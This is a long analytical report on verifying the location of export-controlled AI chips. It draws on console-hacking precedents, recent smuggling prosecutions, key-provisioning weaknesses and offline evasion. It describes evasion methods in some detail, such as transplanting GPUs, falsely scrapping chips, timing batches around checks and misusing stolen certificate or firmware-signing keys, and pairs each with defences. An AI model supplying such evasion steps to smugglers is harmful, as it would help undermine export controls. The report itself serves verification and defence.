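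RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) describes how the console's design limited the harm from any single flaw. Microsoft protected games, the operating system, the hypervisor and the firmware separately, and could replace each one. Breaking one version did not let an attacker decrypt or run later versions. Microsoft could not replace the boot ROM, so it kept the boot ROM small and added random pauses, repeated checks and sensors to detect irregular power.

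In March 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen defeated those protections by disturbing the chip's voltage twice at precise moments. *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026) relays his assessment that the flaw cannot be patched and compromises the console completely. The attack also gives access to the security processor, so an attacker can decrypt games and firmware. TechSpot calls the attack the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences.

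The attack took far more work than the others. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the number of restarts at between about 100,000 and several million. At one restart a second, 100,000 would take just over a day and a million about 12 days, so an owner with an automated test bench could wait that long. The attack applies only to the original model and is impractical for widespread use, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026).

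Weak demand for a hack may also have helped the console resist attack for so long. Microsoft offered a developer mode in which owners could run their own programs, and a University of Waterloo presentation raises this kind of concession as a way to delay attacks.

### What updates can do

Current consoles depend more on their makers' online services. In September 2026, hackers released a jailbreak for Sony's PlayStation 5 that worked on every firmware version except one released less than two weeks earlier. Parker (2026), in *A New PS5 Jailbreak May Have Just Opened The Floodgates To Piracy*, notes that new games often won't start on old firmware. Sony issued another update in October, and a hacker reported partly breaking it within hours, according to Harper (2026), in *Sony Patches PS5 Again*.

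By 3 December, Sony had released four updates in six weeks, and players had to install one of them to play *Grand Theft Auto VI*, according to VGC's *Sony updates PS5 firmware for the fourth time in six weeks* (2026). A hacker was warning people not to update if they wanted to jailbreak their consoles. Sony cannot force owners to install a fix, but it can make them choose between an altered console and the newest games.

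AI tools have made flaws in the PS5 harder to keep secret. The developer Andy Nguyen had found a flaw in its hypervisor and planned to use it in a 2027 release of Linux for the console. In September 2026, someone else found the same flaw with AI and agreed to keep it secret, but a third person found it with AI a few hours later. The second finder then reported it to Sony, as Slashdot's *Developer Abandons 'PS5 Linux' Project After Sony Patches AI-Discovered Exploit* (2026) recounts. If a smuggler kept a flaw in an AI chip secret, others could soon find and report it too, provided that they can examine the same code. This is less likely with Nvidia's chips because the company keeps its security firmware secret.

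A researcher broke the Switch 2's security in October 2026, 16 months after the console's release, using software alone. According to *Nintendo Switch 2* (Z0RN, 2026), the work took about two weeks. The researcher credited AI with helping to modify a game afterwards, but not with the break.

### DVD regions and phone numbers

Console locks control what a device may run. DVD region codes are a closer precedent for location checks because they were meant to tie players to places. Film studios divided the world into six main regions, and a player was supposed to reject discs from any region but its own. The code recorded where the player was meant to be sold, but nothing in the system measured the player's actual location.

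Many owners of DVD players removed the region restriction by typing a code on the remote control. Player makers had little reason to prevent this, because customers liked players that accepted any disc. A chip maker that lost sales because of strict location checks would have a similar incentive to weaken them.

Region codes also relied on encryption, which was meant to let only licensed players read the discs. In 1999, about three years after the first DVDs, programmers released DeCSS, a program that decrypted discs without a licence and could bypass the region code. They had taken a key from a software player in which it was poorly protected. The licensing body could stop new discs from working with that key, but the encryption was so weak that researchers soon worked out others.

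Phones have a closer equivalent to a chip registry. Every mobile phone has an identity number, the IMEI, which it reports to the network. Operators keep blocklists of stolen phones and refuse to connect them. Thieves respond by reprogramming the number or selling the phone in a country whose operators do not use the list. In 2002, Britain made unauthorised reprogramming a crime with a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

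An IMEI is easy to forge because the phone reports it without any proof, whereas copying a chip's serial number would be useless without the chip's device key. The export problem also applies to chips, since a blocked phone still works wherever nobody checks the list, and a chip with a revoked key can still compute if it has no lock.

Phone makers have also used locks to tie handsets to one carrier. Hackers took 11 days to break the first iPhone's protections, according to bushing and colleagues, who list removing the carrier lock as one of the hackers' aims.

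### How long the protections lasted

The table gives the time from each system's release to the break described. The PS5 row covers only the September 2026 break, though hackers had already broken earlier firmware.

| System | Time to break | Type of flaw | Could an update fix it? | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD encryption and region codes | About 3 years | Exposed player key, weak encryption | Not for discs already sold | Any computer with the program |
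| PlayStation 3 | 4 years | Repeated random number | No, the keys were public | Every console sold by then |
| Xbox 360, reset attack | Almost 6 years | Hardware fault caused by a reset signal | Not reliably | Every model, one console at a time |
| Xbox 360, 2025 software break | 19 years | Error in the hypervisor | In principle | Every model with the latest firmware |
| Switch | 13 months | Error in permanent code | Only in new units | Every console sold by then, and other devices with the chip |
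| Xbox One | 12 years | Hardware fault during permanent code | No | Original model, one console at a time |
| PlayStation 5 | Almost 6 years | Software | Yes, until the next flaw | Every console without the newest firmware |
| Switch 2 | 16 months | Software | In principle | Consoles with the vulnerable software |

The type of flaw affects how a maker can respond to a break more than how soon it happens. Errors in permanent code surfaced after 13 months on one console and 12 years on another, but neither maker could repair the units it had sold.

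| Pattern | Precedents | Consequence for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can patch permanent code | Switch, Xbox One | Chips already sold stay vulnerable for as long as they run |
| A shared secret makes a class break | PlayStation 3, DVD | Separate device keys limit a theft to one chip, but one firmware-signing key covers a whole model |
| Online services let a maker exclude altered devices | PlayStation 5, phone blocklists | A verifier can reject old firmware or revoke a key, but an unlocked chip keeps computing |
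| Attacks that need work on each unit spread slowly | Xbox 360, Xbox One | The delay depends on how much an owner will pay to alter each chip |

### Reasons the precedents may mislead

Much of the early console hacking came from hobbyists who wanted to run Linux or their own programs, and piracy followed. Data-centre GPUs already run whatever code their owners choose, so hobbyists have little reason to attack them. At around $30,000 each, the chips are also too expensive for most people to risk damaging. People can rent them cheaply, but they cannot open a rented chip or connect it to laboratory equipment.

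Once an owner has broken a console's protections, the console also needs nothing more from its maker, unless the owner wants new games or online play. A hidden AI chip has to keep passing timing checks, and altered firmware alone does not help it pass them. Consoles, like the mining limiter, are therefore better evidence about the strength of keys and locks than about the strength of a timing check.

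Location verification might not need to last as long as console protection. If an AI chip is useful for five years, a defence that lasted as long as the Xbox One's would outlast the chip. A defence that failed after 13 months, like the Switch's, would cover only about a fifth of the chip's useful life.

Many chip owners also depend on Nvidia for repairs, new software and their next order, and Nvidia could refuse all of these to a customer whose chips fail checks. Nvidia has less leverage over owners than Sony does in one respect, because it does not control which AI models its customers run. Sony can require new firmware for a new game because every official copy runs on Sony's system.

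### Reasons they may understate the danger

Most console owners never circumvent their console's protections, which Barr (2026) attributes to a lack of time and attention in *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles*. When Nintendo had sold 73 million Wiis, bushing and colleagues counted 1 million users of the Homebrew Channel, a program for running unofficial software on the console. That is about one owner in 73, although it leaves out people who only played pirated games. By contrast, a few organisations may each own thousands of smuggled chips, and all of them would have a reason to use a circumvention method that worked.

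Having to alter units one by one is also less of a deterrent when each unit is expensive. Suppose parts and labour cost $200 per unit. That is half the price of a $400 console but 0.7% of the price of a $30,000 chip. The University of Waterloo presentation lists the need for extra hardware among the things that reduce a break's economic impact. This is convincing for console owners, but a smuggler with $30 million worth of chips could hire technicians to alter all 1,000 of them for $200,000.

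The people who broke these consoles were mostly individuals and small groups, whereas a state could assign a full laboratory to one chip model. The times in the table also show only when the public learned of a break, and someone may have managed it earlier. Nguyen had known about the PS5 flaw for some time before AI users found it, and would probably have kept it to himself until 2027.

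## Substituted chips, decoy fleets and moved identities in smuggling cases

Prosecutors in the smuggling cases of 2025 and 2026 describe much simpler methods than those hackers used on consoles. The defendants allegedly relied on false records, new labels and, in one case, thousands of fake servers. These methods break the link between a registry entry and a physical chip, so the verifier checks the wrong object or stops checking. They involve no tampering with the device key or the landmark's clock.

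### Ways to separate a chip from its record

The table shows how six such attacks fare when a landmark sends a signed challenge to every registered chip.

| Attack | What it needs | What it defeats | Does a signed challenge to each chip stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-working replicas | Empty cases, labels, a warehouse | Counting and looking | Yes, a replica has no key |
| Cheaper working chips | Chips the owner may buy freely | An inspection that only checks that the machines run | Yes, they sign with their own keys |
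| A few genuine chips answering for many | A registry that lists sites or servers instead of chips | A check that accepts a reply from any genuine chip | Yes, if every chip must reply |
| Swapped labels | Stickers and some time alone with the machines | A check of serial numbers | Yes, the key does not change with the label |
| Moving the GPU and leaving its identity behind | Skilled soldering | A check of a key stored on the board | Only if the key is inside the GPU |
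| False scrapping | A false report, perhaps with a dead chip as evidence | Any check that drops failed chips from its list | No |

The first four attacks fail as long as the manufacturer, not the owner, records which key belongs to which chip.

### Thousands of dummy servers

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they used a company in Southeast Asia as the apparent customer for about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went on to China in a few weeks of spring 2025.

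When Super Micro's compliance staff wanted to see the servers, the defendants allegedly showed them thousands of non-working replicas at the sites where the customer was supposed to be storing the real ones. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that the staff recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. If each real server held eight GPUs, a common number, the replicas stood in for nearly 17,000 chips.

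Some of the replicas were used again in December 2025, when the Commerce Department came to inspect. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) also describes the indictment's allegations that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases, which suggested that the customer had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

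Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, and must testify if prosecutors ask him to. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is still at large, so the case against them remains unproven. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

The replicas contained nothing that could sign a challenge, so a check of every chip would have exposed them. But the customer claimed to be storing the servers, and a server in storage is unplugged. The customer could have used that excuse for every missing reply until the check-in interval ran out.

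### New labels and front companies

In a case centred on Houston, the false labels were instead meant to get real chips past export checks. In *Criminal Complaint* (2025), Fox, a BIS agent, reports that on 12 May 2025 an undercover colleague saw two workers in a New Jersey warehouse covering Nvidia's labels with ones for "SANDKYAN", a brand that appears not to exist. New labels on the boxes described the contents as adapters made in Taiwan.

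BIS detained goods worth about $30.3 million, including 91 boards that each carried eight H200 GPUs. Altered labels kept agents from identifying the model of another 23 boards. A signed challenge would have identified the GPUs on those boards if the GPUs still worked and someone powered them up.

Bloomberg's *US Detains Two Men Accused of Smuggling Nvidia AI Gear to China* (2025) reports that the Houston operation involved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in total. By December 2025, the owner of a Houston company had pleaded guilty and two other men were in custody, accused of taking part.

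In the other cases, the alleged deception was mostly on paper:

- **Florida, November 2025.** Four people face charges in the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The buyer on record was a property company that had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes.
- **Thailand route, March 2026.** The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* accuses three people of seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips for China through Thailand. Nvidia told CRN, in *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, that they failed its checks and got no GPUs from it.
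- **Taiwan, August 2026.** Prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, 74 of which allegedly reached China. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that they called a senior Nvidia manager the central figure.
- **California, October 2026.** The FBI's investigation led to the arrest of Greg Lui, a company owner accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers with false paperwork and shipments through third countries, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

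C4ADS used procurement, trade and company records instead of prosecutions. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026, bundled into much larger contracts. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Its evidence of smuggling is weaker for Megaspeed, a large Singapore importer of Nvidia hardware. The company's owners may have ties to China, but ownership alone does not show where the chips went.

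C4ADS says its totals almost certainly understate the flow, and they are far smaller than the $510 million in the Super Micro case. Investigators who rely on open records will mostly find smugglers who left a description of the chips in those records.

These cases are evidence about paperwork and inspections. Few of the smuggled chips, if any, faced a timing check, because Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence only in December 2025, after most of the alleged shipments. The cases therefore cannot show how often a timing check would have caught the smugglers, or how many of them could have beaten one. No stolen device key or leased fibre appears in the court record, but this is weak evidence that such attacks are too hard, because smugglers who could fool an auditor with a sticker had no reason to try them.

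### Leaving the identity behind

A GPU is soldered to or mounted on a circuit board and can be moved to another one. If the key used to sign responses to location challenges is in a different component on the board, an owner can leave that board in Malaysia and send the GPU to China on a new one. The old board will keep signing responses from Malaysia, where the GPU is supposed to be. The same trick works if the key belongs to the server's CPU.

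Ordinary workshops can do the soldering. In Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), reporters visited independent repair shops in China that salvage parts from dead boards of banned GPUs and rebuild cards with more memory than Nvidia's versions. One man they met considered it no big deal to desolder a GPU and replace the balls of solder that connect it to the board (reballing). They also spoke to a buyer in the United States who strips graphics cards and ships only the GPUs to Chinese companies.

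The reporting shows that a design cannot rely on the GPU staying on its original board. The shops are ordinary repair businesses that sometimes work on restricted hardware, and none of these people said they were moving an identity to deceive a verifier.

On the H100, the identity key is in the GPU's own fuses and moves with it, so transplanting the GPU would achieve nothing unless the owner had also copied the key. The registry is more likely to be the weak point. If it lists servers or boards by serial number, an entry goes out of date as soon as anyone moves a GPU, even for an honest repair. Listing each GPU by its public key avoids this.

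### Chips that the owner reports as dead

False scrapping, in which an owner reports a working chip as dead, is the hardest of these attacks to stop because the verifier no longer checks the chip. Chips do fail, and a verifier has to remove failed ones from its list or it will keep following up on missing replies indefinitely. Once a working chip is off the list, its owner can ship it anywhere. The verifier would have reason to investigate a chip that stopped replying without explanation, but the scrapping report accounts for this one's silence.

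The number of failures gives some warning. Suppose 5% of chips fail each year, a figure chosen only for illustration, and each chip is worth $30,000.

| Size of fleet | Expected failures | Falsely scrapped | Value | Chance that an honest fleet reports as many failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 10 | $300,000 | About 8% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 100 | $3 million | A few in a million |

The larger fleet looks easy to catch only because the example assumes the verifier knows the true failure rate. A hot or badly run data centre might really lose 6% of its chips a year. An owner could also spread the false reports over several companies, each too small to stand out.

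A better defence is to require the owner to send every failed GPU back to the manufacturer or destroy it in front of a witness. A photograph of a dead board is not enough, because the Chinese repair shops show that a dead board can carry parts worth saving. But a dead chip cannot sign, so the manufacturer has to identify it by its markings, and an owner could put the markings of the chip that went to China on one that really died. The manufacturer would need some way to read the identity of a chip that no longer works, or at least to notice when the same dead chip comes back twice.

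A lock that stops a chip from running without the verifier's permission would limit what smugglers gain by falsely reporting chips as scrapped, because the verifier would stop sending permission to those chips. Nvidia's current chips have no such lock.

### Challenging a whole fleet at once

When a verifier checks chips in batches, an owner who knows the schedule can bring back only the batch that is due and keep the rest abroad. For example, if the verifier checks 1,000 chips over ten weeks, 100 a week, then 900 can be abroad at any moment. Shipping chips back and forth would be slow and risky, but the profit might justify it if the interval between checks is long.

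A simultaneous challenge closes this gap. The landmark sends a different random number to every chip within the same few seconds, and each chip must sign its number. Even an honest owner will have some chips out for repair, so the verifier has to allow for absences. If it allows 2% to be absent, the owner of 10,000 chips could keep 200 of them, worth $6 million, abroad. The verifier can reduce that number by recording which chips are missing each time, since chips that are really under repair should eventually return.

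Signatures prove only that the keys are present. If the keys are in separate components, the owner could keep those components in one room and the GPUs elsewhere. To rule this out, the verifier can set the fleet a task that needs the GPUs to work together. Each chip would fill its memory with a calculation based on the random number, pass the result to another chip, and wait for an answer before continuing.

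A test that requires many successive exchanges between chips magnifies the delay caused by small distances. A relay between Gdansk and Kaliningrad adds a single millisecond, which is easy to hide in the timing slack. But if the test involves 10,000 successive exchanges between chips in the two cities, the distance adds at least 10 seconds, while chips in the same building lose almost no time.

The test fails if the owner moves the whole fleet. Ten thousand chips in Kaliningrad would still be close enough to one another to finish the task on time, and relaying the final result to Gdansk would add the millisecond only once. The verifier therefore also needs a delay bound on the chips' signed replies to establish where the group is. The bound locates some of the chips, and the joint task shows that the rest are near them.

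A ten-minute test once a week would take up 0.1% of a fleet's computing time, plus the time needed to stop and restart customers' work. The trials on rented GPUs and in simulated 5G cells all measured chips individually, so it is unclear how tight the deadline could be.

### How many units to inspect

An inspector who visits in person can't test 2,000 servers, but does not need to. If a fraction *f* of the units are fake and the inspector tests *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one fake is

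1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 10% of the units are fake, each test has a 90% chance of landing on a real one. The chance that all 22 tests land on real units is 0.9²², or just under 10%, so the inspector has about a 90% chance of finding at least one fake.

| Share of units that are fake | Tests for a 90% chance of finding one | Tests for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 7 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
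| 1% | 230 | 459 |

The size of the fleet hardly affects how well sampling works, as long as the fleet is much larger than the sample. Sampling is very good at exposing an operation with thousands of replicas, like the one alleged against Super Micro's co-founder, but poor at catching an owner who diverts one chip in a hundred.

The formula also assumes that a test always recognises a fake. If each test misses half of the fakes, 22 tests find one only 68% of the time. Auditors who only counted boxes and read stickers would have missed nearly all of the alleged replicas, however many they looked at, but switching on any one replica would have exposed it. The alleged smugglers in the Houston case checked more carefully, sending six people to open every box and compare the contents with a list before paying $1 million for the release of the goods in New Jersey, according to Fox.

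A good test would be for the inspector to disconnect the server from the network, send a challenge directly to the GPU, and check the signature against the registry. Disconnecting the server prevents a replica from passing the challenge to a real chip elsewhere.

The inspector should also choose the sample from the registry, not from the shelves, because a random sample of the chips still on the shelves will never include a missing one. The choice has to stay secret until the inspector is in the building, since an owner who learns the 22 serial numbers a week ahead needs to bring back only those 22 chips. A bribed inspector could leak the numbers, so it would be safer for the verifier to draw them and send them once the inspector has arrived.

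## Breaches of key provisioning and insider threats

An inspector who checks a GPU's signature against the registry has to trust that the factory put the right key in the right chip and that nobody kept a copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls protecting the chip's private key the main security issue for proving location remotely. A smuggler who can buy a copy of the key from an insider doesn't need to attack the chip in a laboratory.

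### How a chip gets its key

Chip makers often pay outside companies to package and test their chips, and a chip may receive its key at one of those companies' plants. Chowdhury, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), who work at Intel, describe the process in four steps:

1. During testing, the chip makes its own key from a physically unclonable function or a random number generator. Alternatively, a separate facility makes the keys beforehand and the contractor injects them.
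2. The contractor reads the public half of each key and records it in a signed file with the chip's identifying number.
3. A certificate facility receives the file and asks a certificate authority, which vouches for keys, to sign a certificate for each chip.
4. The contractor writes the certificate into the chip and permanently closes access to that storage.

Certificates contain no secrets, so Chowdhury and colleagues see no added risk in writing them to chips at an outside factory. Making private keys in advance and injecting them into the chips is cheaper, but each key then exists outside its chip for a time, and someone who handles the batch may be able to copy it.

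Even if the private keys never left the chips, a dishonest contractor could replace a public key in the file with one whose private key the contractor holds. Caliptra, an open-source security design started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, includes a check against this. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, the chip attaches an authentication code to its certificate request. A hardware security module, a sealed device that signs without releasing its keys, checks the code before it signs. An insider who knew the secret used to generate that code could still obtain certificates for keys made outside the chip.

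Nvidia has published part of its own certificate chain. For the switch trays that connect GPUs in a rack, NVIDIA (2026) describes a root authority, an intermediate authority at headquarters, and issuers for each manufacturing facility that certify devices directly. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists four of these issuers for one type of tray. Nvidia has not said publicly which plants install the GPUs' identity keys. TSMC makes Nvidia's GPUs in Taiwan and Arizona, and Nvidia has named the American company Amkor and the Taiwanese company SPIL as packaging and testing partners in Arizona.

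Nvidia warns that factory floors may not be very secure. Its *Factory Secure Key Provisioning* describes encrypting the secret fuse data on its way to Tegra processors. The encryption key is stored in the device maker's hardware security module and in the chip's permanent memory. Many chips share this key, so a thief who extracted it from one could decrypt intercepted fuse data for the others.

| Step | Who handles it | What an insider could do |
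|---|---|---|
| Making keys on the chip | Chip designer, test contractor | Weaken the random number generator so that keys are guessable |
| Making keys elsewhere and injecting them | Key facility, test contractor | Copy every key in a batch |
| Sending public keys for certification | Test contractor | Substitute a key made outside a chip |
| Signing certificates | Manufacturer's headquarters, factory issuers | Certify chips that do not exist |
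| Keeping records | Manufacturer, registry operator | Link a key to the wrong chip or owner, or copy any stored private keys |
| Signing firmware | Manufacturer | Approve altered firmware |
| Repair and replacement | Repair centre | Misuse debug access, or register a replacement while the old chip still works |

Repair needs special care because technicians have to inspect a faulty chip's internals. Caliptra has a repair state that reopens most of the debug access used in early testing. Entering it requires a password-like token, and the chip can never return to normal production use afterward. A leaked token would give an owner much more access than a locked chip allows, although whether that access includes the keys depends on the design. Caliptra also has a scrap state that erases the secrets in the fuses.

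### What each theft would allow

| Stolen item | What a smuggler could do | Chips affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device key | Put a copy on a proxy | One | Revoke its certificate |
| Database of device keys | Put copies on proxies without any laboratory work | Every chip in the database | Replace the chips or install new keys in them |
| Certificate-signing key | Certify any number of invented chips | Every chip certified by that issuer comes under suspicion | Revoke the issuer and certify the real chips again |
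| Firmware-signing key | Run altered firmware with a valid signature | Every chip that accepts the key | Change the signing key on each chip |

A database of private keys would spare a smuggler from extracting them in a laboratory, which could take thousands of hours for 10,000 chips. A private key of the kind Caliptra uses takes up 48 bytes, so the keys of 10,000 chips would fit in less than half a megabyte.

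The damage from a stolen certificate-signing key depends on how the registry works. Suppose a smuggler in Malaysia sends 100 GPUs to China and registers 100 invented ones in their place, using the stolen key to certify their keys. A server near the landmark holds the invented GPUs' keys and answers every challenge on time. This works if the registry accepts any key with a valid Nvidia certificate, but not if it takes its keys directly from reliable production records, because the invented GPUs won't be in those records and the real ones will be unaccounted for.

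A smuggler with a stolen firmware-signing key could remove a lock from real chips, or alter the security processor's firmware to copy the chips' identity keys. Caliptra has room for 16 firmware-signing keys and fuses for retiring them after sale, and NVIDIA introduced firmware revocation before the H100 generation. But a smuggler would not willingly retire keys or revoke firmware on the chips.

### Four thefts and what they cost

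In March 2011, the security company RSA disclosed that intruders had taken data about its SecurID tokens, devices that display login codes calculated from a secret number called a seed. CNNMoney (2012) reported that over 40 million tokens were affected. RSA did not reveal exactly what the intruders took, but Channel Insider's *RSA to Reissue SecurID Tokens* reports that many experts suspected they had stolen the seeds, which nobody can change once they are in a token.

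RSA's chairman, Coviello, told a congressional committee that the company discovered the attack while it was in progress, but too late to stop the theft (*Written Testimony*, 2011). Even so, this was unusually fast. In a Verizon study he cited, outsiders had alerted the victim in 86% of breaches. On 2 June, RSA confirmed that someone had used the stolen data in an attempted attack on the defence company Lockheed Martin, according to ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011). Coviello said in October that the attack had failed and that it was the only such case RSA knew of.

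RSA then offered to replace the tokens of virtually all its customers, as *RSA Security offers to replace SecurID tokens* (2011) reports. Lockheed alone replaced 45,000 tokens, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*. Computerworld's *EMC expects RSA breach cost US$81.3 million* (2011) puts the cost of helping customers at $66.3 million between April and June, not counting improvements to RSA's own security. At the end of June, EMC held a reserve of $81.3 million for the work.

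That reserve would buy only about 2,700 AI chips at $30,000 each. RSA could mail its customers cheap new tokens, but a GPU's identity key is inside the GPU. The chip maker does have one advantage over RSA, which is that it doesn't need to keep the private half of a chip's key. The server that checks a SecurID code needs the same seed as the token, so somebody has to store a second copy.

In February 2015, The Intercept published documents leaked by Edward Snowden that described how American and British intelligence agencies had broken into Gemalto, a Dutch maker of SIM cards, and collected SIM keys in bulk. The stolen keys were on their way from Gemalto to phone networks, which need copies of them. Gemalto concluded that the agencies had probably attacked it in 2010 and 2011, but said they had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale there. It did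 not recall its cards or publish a repair cost.

In 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ leaked two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates and their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and criminals soon used them to disguise malware. Blocking everything signed with the certificates would also have blocked genuine old Nvidia drivers. The keys were for Windows software, so they did not let anyone sign GPU firmware.

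In 2023, a ransomware group stole and published data from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker. The security company Binarly found firmware-signing keys for 57 products in the files, and Intel Boot Guard keys for 116. Boot Guard checks a computer's first start-up code. MSI could not replace the Boot Guard keys on computers it had already sold, because their processors or chipsets hold a permanent record of which key to trust. Neither Nvidia nor MSI has published what its leak cost to repair.

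Lapsus$ and the ransomware group publicised their thefts because they wanted something from the victims. The intelligence agencies kept quiet, and their attack on Gemalto became public only through a leak about four years later. A smuggler with stolen device keys would also keep quiet, so a verifier should not assume it would hear of a theft.

A senior Nvidia manager and a Super Micro co-founder allegedly had roles in the smuggling cases of 2026, which suggests that some insiders would be willing to help smugglers. Neither case involves stolen keys, but an insider who can change a chip's record may not need the keys.

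### Defences and their limits

If each chip generates its own key, there is no database of private keys, which would be the main target for a thief. But the contractor's test equipment still has to link each public key to a real chip. CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra specification doesn't cover testing and set-up at contractors, so each manufacturer has to secure that stage itself.

An HSM makes a signing key hard to copy, but it does not stop an intruder who has access to the HSM from signing with the key. In 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, obtained more than 500 false certificates for websites by using the HSMs that held the company's signing keys. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks of the public discovery.

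Requiring two people to approve each use of a signing key prevents a single employee from misusing it. This works well for signing firmware, which a manufacturer releases fairly rarely. A factory that certifies thousands of chips a day has to approve certificate requests in batches, and two honest people could easily approve 10,000 requests without noticing that 100 were for chips that don't exist. To catch this, they would need a separate count of the chips that passed testing, preferably from someone who cannot request certificates.

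The DigiNotar case helped persuade browser makers to support public certificate logs. Anyone can add a certificate to such a log, but nobody can remove or alter an entry without leaving evidence. The logs work well for websites because a site's owner can spot a certificate that they never requested. A nonexistent chip has no owner to report its certificate, so a log of chip certificates would be useful only if somebody compared it with production records. The log would also let competitors count Nvidia's output. It would not reveal a copied device key, because copying a key creates no new certificate.

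Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes a status service that verifiers can use to check whether Nvidia has revoked a chip's certificate. If someone steals an issuer's signing key, Nvidia can revoke the issuer, but every legitimate chip that the issuer certified will then fail verification too. Using separate issuers for each factory limits the number of chips affected.

A stolen issuer key is easier to recover from than a leaked database of the chips' private keys, because the private keys inside the real chips remain secret. The manufacturer can sign new certificates for the public keys in its records, and the verifier can store those certificates if the chips cannot. This requires records the thief could not alter, such as a copy the registry operator made when each chip left the factory.

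### When a government controls the manufacturer

These defences assume that the manufacturer wants the check to work. A verifier in another country must also consider that the manufacturer's government might order the manufacturer to cheat. The United States could, for example, make Nvidia certify chips that don't exist to hide real American chips from an international inspection, or revoke the certificates of working chips abroad. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* notes that anyone who relies on Nvidia's attestation has to trust its key hierarchy.

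Governments have sought companies' keys and signatures before. In 2013, an American court forced the email service Lavabit to hand over its private encryption keys. In 2016, another ordered Apple to write and sign software that would help the FBI get into a locked iPhone. Apple refused, and the government withdrew the case after finding another way in, so no higher court decided whether the government could compel a company to sign code. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had any.

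A government could also put pressure on a contractor that tests the chips in its country. An American verifier that trusts Nvidia might still depend on a foreign company's staff and test machines. Requiring several people to approve each signature would offer little protection if one government could compel them all, but splitting the approval between countries would help.

A foreign verifier would be safer with certificates of its own. The Open Compute Project, which publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, has a specification that lets several parties each certify a device under their own root key. But Nvidia currently accepts only its own attestation certificates for the separate security chips that protect parts of its systems.

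Caliptra could also limit what a compelled manufacturer can do after the sale. CHIPS Alliance describes firmware that needs signatures from both the manufacturer and the chip's owner. If a verifier, rather than the owner, held the second signing key, the manufacturer could not change the firmware alone. Caliptra also has fuses for adding random data after delivery, and a chip can derive a new key from that data. A verifier's staff could add the data in person and register the new key, though they would have to visit every chip. A copy of the factory secret would then not be enough to imitate the chip.

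Even a second key is stored in silicon that the manufacturer designed, and a hidden way to read it would defeat the arrangement. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for checks built into chips. For agreements between rival states, they propose separate monitoring devices that both sides have vetted and that engineers could add to existing hardware. These devices would check how the chips are used, but a state that distrusts the manufacturer would still have to send inspectors to check where the chips are.

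## Offline chips and the length of the check-in interval

The simplest way to evade a location check is to stop answering it. An owner can unplug the network cable or block the landmark's messages, which requires no stolen key, leased fibre or technical skill. How much this helps the owner depends on whether the verifier's system can stop chips from working or only report on them.

If a system only reports chips' locations, a chip that goes offline keeps computing. Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, accepts that taking chips offline is comparatively easy but argues that it would raise suspicion. BIS could then focus on chips that had regularly shown they were in a permitted country and then stopped. In a system with a lock, a chip slows or stops if it goes too long without new permission, so a smuggler who keeps it offline eventually loses the use of it.

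Burga's draft rule for BIS would accept chips that either prove their location regularly, for example every month, or lose much of their usefulness when their operating licence is revoked. The location requirement would start 60 days after publication and the licence requirement after ten months.

### What Nvidia's software does when contact is lost

NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* only reports on machines. Its release notes describe a portal that shows when each machine was last seen, which machines are offline, and what share of the fleet has been online over the past ten days. Up to version 1.9, the notes list no feature that slows or stops a GPU.

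Nvidia designed the software for customers who want to keep their own machines healthy, so the customer controls most of what happens when a machine stops reporting. Customers can set the service to remove machines automatically after they have been offline for a set period, although it keeps a record of them. They also write the alert rules and can mute an alert for the whole fleet, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*. The agent also has an offline mode that saves its data to local files (NVIDIA, 2026). A verifier would therefore need its own list of machines and its own alerts for missed check-ins.

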